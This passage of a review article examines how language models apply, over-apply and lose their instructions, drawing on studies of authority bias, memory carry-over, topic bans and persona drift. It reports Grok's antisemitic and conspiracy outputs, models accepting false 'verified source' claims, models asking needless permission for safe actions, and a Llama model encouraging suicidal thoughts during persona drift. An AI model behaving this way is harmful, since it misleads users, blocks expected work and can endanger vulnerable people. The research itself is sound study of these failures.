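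Anthropic recommends giving a reason for an instruction instead of adding emphasis. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given this reason can also avoid other symbols the engine can't pronounce, and has less reason to avoid ellipses in a file that won't be read aloud.

Models can over-apply an instruction even when it isn't emphatic. Anthropic warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes Opus 4.6 to overuse tools. It also advises developers to delete instructions telling Opus 5 to verify its work, because the model already does this well and may check too much if told to. "Be concise" may have helped with a wordier model, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that it can make GPT-5.6's replies too short. All these instructions correct a habit of an older model, and they become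 excessive once the habit is gone.

### Saying it twice

The last column of the *Control Illusion* table shows the effect of repeating the task, but not the rule. The task description appears in both the system message and the user's message, as when an operator sets up an email-writing assistant and a user then asks for an email. With the task repeated, five of the six models followed the system's rule less often, though the drop was negligible on the two smallest. GPT-4o mini followed it more often. The longer prompts produced the same pattern. Models may treat the user's message as a new version of the request that replaces the old one, including its rule.

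The evidence on repeating rules comes mainly from developers. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 did best on long documents when the instructions appeared both before and after the text. When they appeared only once, putting them before the text worked better. Anthropic advises putting them after the text for Claude, so the best position apparently depends on the model.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, therefore explained some tools both in its system prompt and in the tools' own descriptions. Anthropic removed these duplicates for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Altogether, it cut more than 80% of the system prompt with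 no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic kept some of that guidance. It moved instructions for code review and verification into "skills", separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and left the instructions for using tools in the tool descriptions. Anthropic had originally included especially strict guidance to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. These are rare, so a coding benchmark could easily miss a small increase in them.

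One of the deleted rules was that Claude should write no comments in code by default and never more than one short line. The wording was so broad that the rule was wrong for users who wanted fuller documentation and for complicated code that needed it. Anthropic accepted those errors because older models' comments were often incorrect. The replacement rule is to match the style of the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

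OpenAI reports that, in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised GPT-5.6's scores by roughly 10 to 15% and used 41 to 66% fewer tokens. The company calls these ranges directional. It makes prompts leaner by removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions as well as deleting repeated instructions, so cutting repetition may account for only part of the gain.

OpenAI advises developers to state each rule once, because repeating phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe actions that the user plainly expects. Repetition apparently makes the rule broader as well as stronger, since the model starts asking about actions the developer never meant the rule to cover.

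Even so, one of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6.2 tells the model in several ways to keep working until it has finished the task. Repetition may still be useful for behaviour that a model tends to neglect.

### Prompts that contradict themselves

Long prompts also accumulate contradictions. When Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that included both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder.

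According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1, the model tended to follow whichever of two conflicting instructions was nearer the end of the prompt. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen and gpt-oss tended to follow the earlier one when both were in a single message, so a developer can't rely on either pattern without testing the model in use. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier OpenAI models but can also be more sensitive to text in skill files and in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. If a skill file contains unclear or conflicting guidance, the model may pause with the work unfinished.

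OpenAI strongly recommends checking such files for instructions that could influence the model, and stating that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. The evidence on whether stating priorities helps is mixed. According to Zeng, Lee and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. But an explicit rule worked much better on the newer models in the WhoWins tests, especially with thinking enabled.

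With GPT-6.2, OpenAI's programming interface also began placing the contents of its separate "instructions" field after the rest of the input. OpenAI recommends using this field only for guidance on the current request, and putting standing instructions in a developer message at the start, where the system can reuse its earlier processing of them. A developer who keeps a standing policy in the "instructions" field could unknowingly move it to the end of the context by upgrading, which would make the policy stronger if the model gives more weight to later text.

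### Orders from the boss

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models defer to social rank. They put both conflicting rules into one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to 90% of experts and a minority. The table shows how often three of the models obeyed the rule from the source with higher standing.

| Model | System message over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
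|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that these cues influence models more than the system role does. They suggest that models learn social hierarchies from the huge amount of ordinary text in their initial training, but encounter the distinction between system and user mainly in later training.

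The comparison favours the social cues, however, because the system's rule in the test of roles came in a separate, earlier message, and models often follow later instructions over earlier ones. The social test balanced the order of the rules and which rule each source endorsed, so a model that ignored the labels would follow the CEO in half of the replies that obeyed either rule. If many of Claude's replies obeyed neither, its 26.6% could reflect no deference to the CEO. Only rates above 50% clearly show that a label mattered. GPT-4o mini exceeded 50% on all three cues, and Claude did so on the majority cue.

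Other results also suggest a real but modest effect. Zeng, Lee and colleagues report rates of 51 to 61% for the two Llama models with the longer prompts, and 31 to 37% for Qwen. Order could matter more than the label. Claude obeyed the majority's rule 75.6% of the time in one order and 30.8% in the other, a difference Geng and colleagues attribute to recency.

If a user reports that the CEO wants at least 300 words and the intern wants fewer than 50, most employees would write the longer version, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily over-applying the CEO's instruction. Deferring to claimed authority is risky, though, because anyone can type "the CEO requires" and the model usually can't check whether it's true.

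A person's credentials may matter less than an explicit statement of who is in charge. In a pilot test in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience produced only a 6% asymmetry, which was not statistically significant (p = .23). Stating the authority relationship explicitly was more effective.

### "According to the verified source"

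Claimed authority has a much larger effect on what models accept as fact. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions in three forms: with no source, with a note attributing the correct answer to a verified source, and with a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a verified source. The models answered in their own words. For the questions that a model answered correctly without a source, Kumar and Chopra counted how often it switched to the wrong answer when given the note with that answer.

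| Model | Correct answers that the note reversed |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% |

Seven of the eight models were highly susceptible, including GPT-5.4, which nearly always followed system rules in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. Reliably following the instruction hierarchy doesn't protect a model from false claims, because the hierarchy ranks instructions and a note about a trivia answer isn't an instruction. Gemini's result shows this level of deference isn't inevitable.

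The note's wording mattered too. On all five open models, a hedged suggestion reversed the fewest answers and the "verified source" reversed the most, although two intermediate wordings didn't always rank in the expected order. The wrong answer was the same each time, so its presence in the prompt can't explain the difference. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) similarly found that 11 models accepted wrong answers in mathematical, legal and medical reasoning more often when the endorser was described as more expert. Expert endorsements also made the models more confident in their errors.

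Most of the models deferred less to a user than to the source. Kumar and Chopra repeated the test with a user who wrote, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]". On Grok, the source raised the rate of wrong answers by 79.6 points, while the user raised it by 0.8. On GPT-5.4, the source raised it by 34.5 points and the user lowered it by 3.1. The two effects were closer in size on Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models.

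"Pretty sure" is weaker than "verified", which could explain part of the gap. A follow-up on three open models controlled for this by quoting the same claim each time and attributing it to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". The expert source still had an advantage of 20 to 50 points.

The researchers also looked for this difference inside the models. For each kind of note, they recorded a model's internal activity with and without it, and scaled the average change to length 1 to get a direction, v. They then took the model's state at a given point, a list of numbers h, and removed the part that lay along v by computing h′ = h − (h·v)v. On Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11.

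The separation is incomplete. The two directions are nearly parallel (cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99), and on OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. Still, the results suggest that training a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes may do little to reduce its deference to sources.

Developers would want to keep some of that deference, because models look things up when their own knowledge may be wrong or out of date. A model that dismissed every source would gain nothing from a search. Kumar and Chopra therefore recommend testing both whether a model uses correct evidence and whether it rejects false claims. They tested only the models' answers, so we don't know from their work whether an agent that accepts a false claim from a tool would also act on it.

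## Why do instructions surface in answers they have nothing to do with?

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, kept answering ordinary questions and then bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people there. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes Grok's reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave a statistic and then moved on to attacks on white farmers. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that a user who asked how often HBO had changed its name got a similar answer.

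Grok may have been following an instruction as written when it kept talking about "white genocide", though the behavior looks like system-prompt bleed. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its system prompts from then on. It did not publish the wording of the unauthorized change.

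Grok's own explanations are weak evidence. It told Fortune that its creators had instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote that narrative, it said no. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* describes a text that Grok presented as its verbatim prompt, which included an instruction to reflect the narrative in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". If the real prompt contained those words, Grok didn't over-apply the instruction. But models readily invent plausible prompts, and Grok was also citing users' posts and news reports about the affair.

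Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted that the text was genuine. He suspected that a separate model had received the instruction and wrote a "Post Analysis" that xAI's software inserted into Grok's context. xAI later blamed the response bot's "prompt", which leaves it unclear exactly where the text appeared.

The irrelevance of the replies doesn't prove that an instruction caused them, either. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the model itself would have affected only relevant questions. But his colleague Mark Riedl pointed out that further training can also make a model apply a new pattern too widely, as happened when OpenAI's models began habitually mentioning goblins. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives another counterexample from 2024, when Anthropic amplified the features inside a Claude model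 that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

### Grok in July 2025

Better evidence of over-application came two months later. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes when nobody had raised the subject. People suspected two recent additions to its prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that these instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views it could substantiate.

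xAI blamed different lines. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three lines as the cause:

- a statement that Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
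- an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response
- an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

The company found that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, and to match a thread's tone even when the thread contained hate speech.

This time the wording is public, and none of it calls for antisemitism. Whoever wrote the line about tone presumably wanted relaxed replies to relaxed posts. Grok applied it too widely, to hateful posts as well, and too strongly, giving it priority over rules that should have come first. The ablations also compared the bot's behaviour with and without particular lines, which nobody outside xAI could do in May.

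Even so, xAI published no rates and didn't say whether any one line was enough on its own. It also had an interest in blaming stray code rather than its model. The line about giving offence comes fairly close to permitting some of what followed.

### Saved memories and preferences

Controlled studies can measure this kind of carry-over directly. Many of them concern the notes that chatbots save about their users.

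*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) gave ten models a user's saved profile and asked them to write to a third party, such as a tax agent or a landlord's screening company. Each profile had about 152 entries, including five preferences such as tone, formatting or a nickname. Human annotators decided beforehand which preferences suited which message, and kept only the clear cases. A judge model checked whether each preference showed up in the message.

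The models often applied preferences that didn't fit. One began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Another explained a user's rental history from a comedian's perspective. Few models would do this unprompted, so nearly all of this behavior must come from the saved preferences.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each with saved memories that included irrelevant ones from other areas of the user's life. The median model used a memory inappropriately on 53% of the questions. This overstates the everyday rate, because the researchers searched for questions that made models fail and counted a question as a failure if even one of three answers misused a memory. They also tested whether models used helpful memories.

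The table shows six models that took both tests.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Questions with an irrelevant memory used | Questions with a useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% | 91.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% | 17.5% | 55.0% |
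| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 4.0% | 23.0% |

Llama's low rate of using irrelevant memories is partly due to ignoring memories in general, since it also missed more than half of the useful ones. A model can limit its use of irrelevant memories without missing so many useful ones. Claude Opus 4.5, which took only the second test, used irrelevant memories on 18% of the questions and missed useful ones on 2%.

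In one test, GPT-5.2 almost never brought up an irrelevant memory, but in another it applied 41% of the unsuitable preferences. One possible reason is that a model can follow "prefers a humorous tone" as an instruction, whereas a fact about the user's schooling gives it nothing to do. The tests differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Irrelevant memories surfaced in answers mostly when they resembled the question, typically by sharing a phrase or a broad theme with it. When Pulipaka and colleagues paired each question with another user's memories, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer.

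The software that selects memories contributes to the problem. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without four memory systems. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references on questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. With the memory systems, it scored between 25.7 and 69.0. The systems kept retrieving entries even when nothing in the store matched the question.

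In PersistBench, a stricter filter that admitted only memories with over 60% similarity to the question cut the average failure rate on irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%. But it also discarded most of the useful memories, which raised the failure rate on those from 20% to 97%.

Users don't always want a model to use their memories, even relevant ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers with and without the person's memories. When the prompt told the model to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged the model to personalise whenever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose pairs in which the memories made a large difference,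 so people's preferences would probably be weaker for typical answers.

Results also varied by model. Under the ordinary prompt, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories to those without (48.1% to 36.5%), but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories (59.5% to 30.7%).

### A detail about the user in the system prompt

Operators can also write facts about users into the system prompt. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) examined whether such a fact has more effect there than in the user's message. They told six models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, then asked for descriptions of all the groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexual people in religious terms when the system prompt identified the user as a Christian, and in secular terms when the user's message did.

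The researchers scored each description with a sentiment classifier. For each group described, they calculated the range between the most and least negative descriptions given to different audiences, then averaged these ranges. The average was larger with the system prompt on five of the six models, and the difference was greatest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335. GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference.

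Neumann and colleagues attribute the gap to position, but the wording differed too. The user's message contained only "I am" and the name of the group. The system prompt named the group and then instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The models may therefore have been following a badly conceived instruction.

The same problem affects a second experiment, in which models ranked cases by priority. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote its ranking of organ transplant patients in an imitation of Black American speech, and it ranked them in a different order than when the user's message supplied the same fact. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have needed to put identical sentences in both places, as Laddha and colleagues did with their conflicting instructions.

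### Does forbidding a topic make a model mention it?

Many instructions are bans, such as "do not mention rival brands". People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory, this happens because checking for the thought keeps it in mind. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that language models were similarly more likely to mention a topic when the prompt named it, even if the prompt forbade it. The researchers also found that training could teach models to avoid a topic named in the prompt.

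Banning a word in a prompt could make a model more likely to use it than if the prompt had never mentioned it, but naming the word might be enough to cause that. The ban itself would be backfiring if the word were more likely than when the prompt named it without forbidding it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, compared a ban with no mention at all. Qwen2.5 7B had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, for example by naming the capital of France. Rana measured the probability P₀ that the model would give the obvious word, then added an instruction not to use it and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The rate of violations roughly followed this formula:

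violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

This gives 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it would always have used. The measured rates were similar, at 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was at least 0.8. So the ban usually worked, but it failed most often for the words the model was most likely to use without it.

Rana compared the banned word's probability with and without the ban to see whether the ban backfired. The ban raised the probability in 27% of the 624 prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of the other 1,876, or about 16% of prompts overall. In most of the failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or barely changed it.

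When the ban failed, it typically backfired only if the word was unlikely to begin with. Among prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the ban failed on 62 of 1,004, and in those 62 it raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Part of this increase comes from looking only at failures, since a word has to be probable to appear. One-word answers are also an unusually hard test, because the model has few good alternatives to the obvious word, whereas an assistant told not to name rival brands has plenty of other things to write about.

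*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measures how easily a concept can be recovered from a model's internal activity. Recovery was easiest after a plain mention, somewhat harder after a ban, and much harder when the prompt didn't name the concept. Banning a concept therefore seems to weaken the effect of naming it without cancelling that effect. A ban activated a concept more than a plain mention did only occasionally, and only in particular parts of the models.

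In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report an "ironic rebound" in open models. They told nine models not to mention a word, inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. The probability was highest soon after the instruction, especially when the inserted text was on a related topic. In gpt-oss-20b, the effect was minimal or even reversed.

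The main baseline, however, was the same ban followed by the longest inserted texts. A word may become more likely simply because the prompt has just named it, so the result could be ordinary priming. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, were also old and had not been trained to follow instructions.

Describing what the model should do avoids naming the forbidden thing. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that write out reasoning for an answer they already know. Telling them not to reveal the answer made their reasoning depend on it more, while giving them a structure to follow avoided this. Rana also suggests positive wording but didn't test it. On the cooking site, "recommend only pans that we sell" would rule out rival brands without naming any.

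### Four possible causes

One explanation for irrelevant carry-over is that the model misjudges what is relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement directly by giving models a request and a saved preference, then asking whether the preference should dominate the answer, support it or play no part. For instance, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to help them sleep.

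People ignored the preference in 86% of the cases where that was the right choice. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 38%, GPT-4.1 in 28%, GPT-5 in 12% and Qwen2.5 7B in 6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the four, did worst.

A different result suggests that some models can judge relevance but don't act on it. Yoon and colleagues added an instruction to include suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of including unsuitable preferences fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its rate for suitable ones fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. The unsuitable rate also fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (53.0% to 14.0%), GPT-5.2 (41.0% to 21.5%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (61.2% to 40.7%). Gemini was evidently able to identify unsuitable preferences, such as a preference for jokes when writing to a tax agent. The two studies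 may be compatible, because Yoon and colleagues kept only clear cases, while Feng and colleagues asked for finer distinctions.

Gemini's improvement fits literal obedience better. On this view, a model treats "prefers a humorous tone" as a rule with no exceptions. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning increased the use of unsuitable preferences as well as suitable ones in both model families they compared. If poor judgement were the main problem, more reasoning should have helped. The results in PersistBench were mixed, however. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 used irrelevant memories less often than the ordinary version (49.5% against 61.5%), while the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B used them more often (91.0% against 76.0%).

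A model might also infer that everything in its prompt matters. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be relevant, so they look for the point of an odd detail. This habit is sensible with people, but it misleads a model when software has added the detail automatically.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request. In simplified form, the probability of an intention i, given the request q and the memory m, is

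P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Suppose the memory suggests an 80% chance that the user wants energetic music and a 20% chance that they want something calm. Someone who wanted energetic music might ask for sleep audio 1% of the time, and someone who wanted calm music 50% of the time. If the user asks for sleep audio, multiplying these probabilities gives 0.008 for energetic music and 0.1 for calm music, so the chance that they want energetic music falls to about 7%. A method based on this idea resolved about 80% of the bad cases that the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant. The method is a promising fix, but this result doesn't show what caused the errors.

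Finally, instructions may surface simply because the words in the context prime the model. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, models gave saved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. They suggest that this extra attention causes the errors.

Attention alone is weak evidence of cause. In Rana's results, Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Experiments that boost attention directly are a better test, and the boost can make a model echo its instructions. The finding that another user's memories seldom surface doesn't rule out priming, since priming should also be strongest between related texts.

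### A test to tell them apart

An experiment using the cooking site's line about its spring sale could separate these causes. It would start from the earlier measure of scope, based on condolence letters that mention the sale, then change one thing at a time. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the main cause.

| Change | Failed judgement | Everything must matter | Literal obedience | Priming |
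|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "only when the customer is shopping" | Small drop | Large drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| Explain that software adds the line to every chat | Small drop | Large drop | Small drop | Small drop |
| Replace "Mention our spring sale" with "A spring sale is on" | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop | Small drop |
| Ask in a separate chat whether a sale belongs in such a letter | Often "yes" | "No" | "No" | "No" |

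If none of the changes to the prompt helps much and the model still answers "no" in the separate chat, priming is the most likely cause. Several causes could also act together, and then more than one change would produce a moderate drop.

The extra instruction that Yoon and colleagues tested resembles the change in the top row. It helped Gemini greatly, but literal obedience and the belief that everything must matter both predict a large drop, so this result can't distinguish between them. Doing so would require the other changes.

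xAI could have run a simpler version on the May 2025 prompt. If that prompt did tell Grok to raise the subject "even if the query is unrelated", deleting those words and asking about Gunnar Henderson again would have shown whether Grok was being obedient or over-applying the rest.

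## How long does an assigned persona or standing instruction last?

Operators usually want a system prompt to apply to a whole conversation, but its effect can fade well before the end. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this happens by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy.

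After eight rounds, the researchers went back through the transcript. At each round, they replaced the latest message to one of the chatbots with a probe question, such as one asking what it does as a tourist in London. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The probes never became part of the conversation, so they couldn't affect later rounds.

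Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, which covered languages, characters, answer formats and facts to remember, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo both drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds. Llama 2 also began to follow the instruction given to its conversation partner. It had never seen that instruction, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages.

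Both models date from 2023, and even a small later model can do fairly well on a similar task. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to answer only in French while an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter of a story. It stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of 32 conversations.

### Longer conversations

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 100 rounds. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played fictional characters such as HAL 9000. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and tastes or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

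The personas faded in both kinds of dialogue, but more in the ones about ordinary tasks. Each model's answers also became more like the ones it gave without a persona. The personas were still in the context, because even the longest dialogues fitted within every model's context limit. At first, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than models without one, but this difference shrank as the personas faded.

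Models also follow simple formatting rules less consistently as a conversation goes on. In the 50-turn conversations of *SEQUOR*, average compliance with a single rule from the first message fell by 26% by the last turn. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, it fell by at most 12%. When the user replaced the rule every ten turns, compliance returned to its initial level each time, then often fell faster than it had after the first rule. The software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, which may explain some of the decline.

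*ANIMASK* (2026) reports the opposite result for characters in simulated stories. Six models kept to their characters' knowledge, relationships and traits for the full length of a story, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. The median run showed no decline for any model. When the same models weren't given a written persona, they guessed the character from the story so far, and their portrayals moved further from that persona as the story grew. The written personas may have lasted because every scene of a story gives a model a reason to act in character, unlike a request for a shortbread recipe.

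### Reminders and corrections

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested whether added instructions could slow the decline. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The 1,200 conversations had 28 messages each, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated how strongly the student had shown each of 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

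The researchers compared three kinds of intervention with no intervention. The first was a two-sentence reminder to the model to remember its persona, and the second was a "full persona" message that repeated the whole description. The researchers gave each of these either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value. In the third, a separate monitor model wrote a correction based on which symptoms had become too weak or too strong. Each intervention was visible to the model playing the persona for only one reply.

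| Intervention | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when interventions could begin to work. Most of the drop under tailored correction happened before then. Waiting for drift before intervening was not consistently better than following the fixed schedule, although it usually led to more interventions.

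The 87% figure probably overstates how well the tailored corrections worked. The monitor saw ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could coach the model on what the judges would look for. The decline without intervention may also overstate how much of the persona was lost, because a student who has already described a bad maths lesson may move on to other subjects.

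Leins and colleagues cite several other studies of falling compliance. Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that compliance falls as conversations get longer across several model architectures, and Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models gradually return to their default behaviour. Work by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) suggests that the models don't forget the persona. When asked directly, they can still give answers that fit it, even after they stop showing it in open conversation.

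### A persona that survives only in the history

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting as if Paul were someone else and told its user that it couldn't reach them on Discord, even though they were talking on Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the failure to the surrounding software, which included the persona in the system prompt when a session began but left it out on every later turn. The conversation history was still there, including everything the agent had said as Paul.

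The failure had followed a series of "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt the agent to check for work. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these messages had crowded out the persona. But when the persona was in the system prompt on every turn, the agent never failed in 46 tests, including a replay of the original incident.

The main experiment varied the system prompt and the number of heartbeats before a person wrote to the agent. With the persona in the system prompt throughout, none of 20 sessions failed. Without it, 37 of 40 failed, including all ten with only one heartbeat. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party, didn't recognise the chat channel, or replied to the person with a code meant for heartbeats.

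The agent didn't always revert when its persona was removed from the system prompt. It stayed in character in all 20 sessions that came right after a conversation with a person that often mentioned the persona. It's unclear whether this was because the sender was human or because the messages were about Paul, since heartbeats were neither sent by a human nor about Paul.

Putting the persona back in the system prompt restored it in all ten sessions. Telling the agent it was mistaken worked less well, returning only 13 of 37 failed sessions to normal conversation. Even then, normal conversation did not always mean the persona was back. When a person asked 18 apparently recovered agents who was speaking, only one still spoke as Paul, and most of the others called themselves Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt still spoke as Paul.

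These results come from one model and one software setup. The software's own system prompt stayed in place throughout, so the agent may have adopted an identity suggested by that prompt, not just the default one from its training.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a measure of this default identity inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They recorded the model's internal activity as a list of numbers and averaged it over the answers for each role, then did the same for the model as its ordinary self.

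The Assistant Axis is the ordinary model's average activity minus its average activity when playing roles. Projecting the model's current activity onto this axis shows how close it is to its usual assistant persona. The axis closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most from one another.

The researchers then used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This is the reverse of what happened when models played HAL 9000 and the student with ADHD, where their behaviour became less like the assigned character.

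The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The model's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. The earlier conversation still mattered indirectly, because it shaped what the user wrote.

Moving away from the assistant persona doesn't always cause harm, but it makes harm more likely. In one test conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues limited the drift with "activation capping", which prevents the projection from falling below a minimum τ. If h is the model's activity and v is the axis scaled to length 1, the new activity is

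h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

If τ is 5 and the projection h·v is 3, the formula adds 2 units along the axis to bring the projection up to 5. A projection of 7 stays the same. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to prompts that used a persona to elicit them by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Capping is unsuitable when a model needs to leave the assistant persona behind, such as to play a villain.

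### Where conversations between models end up

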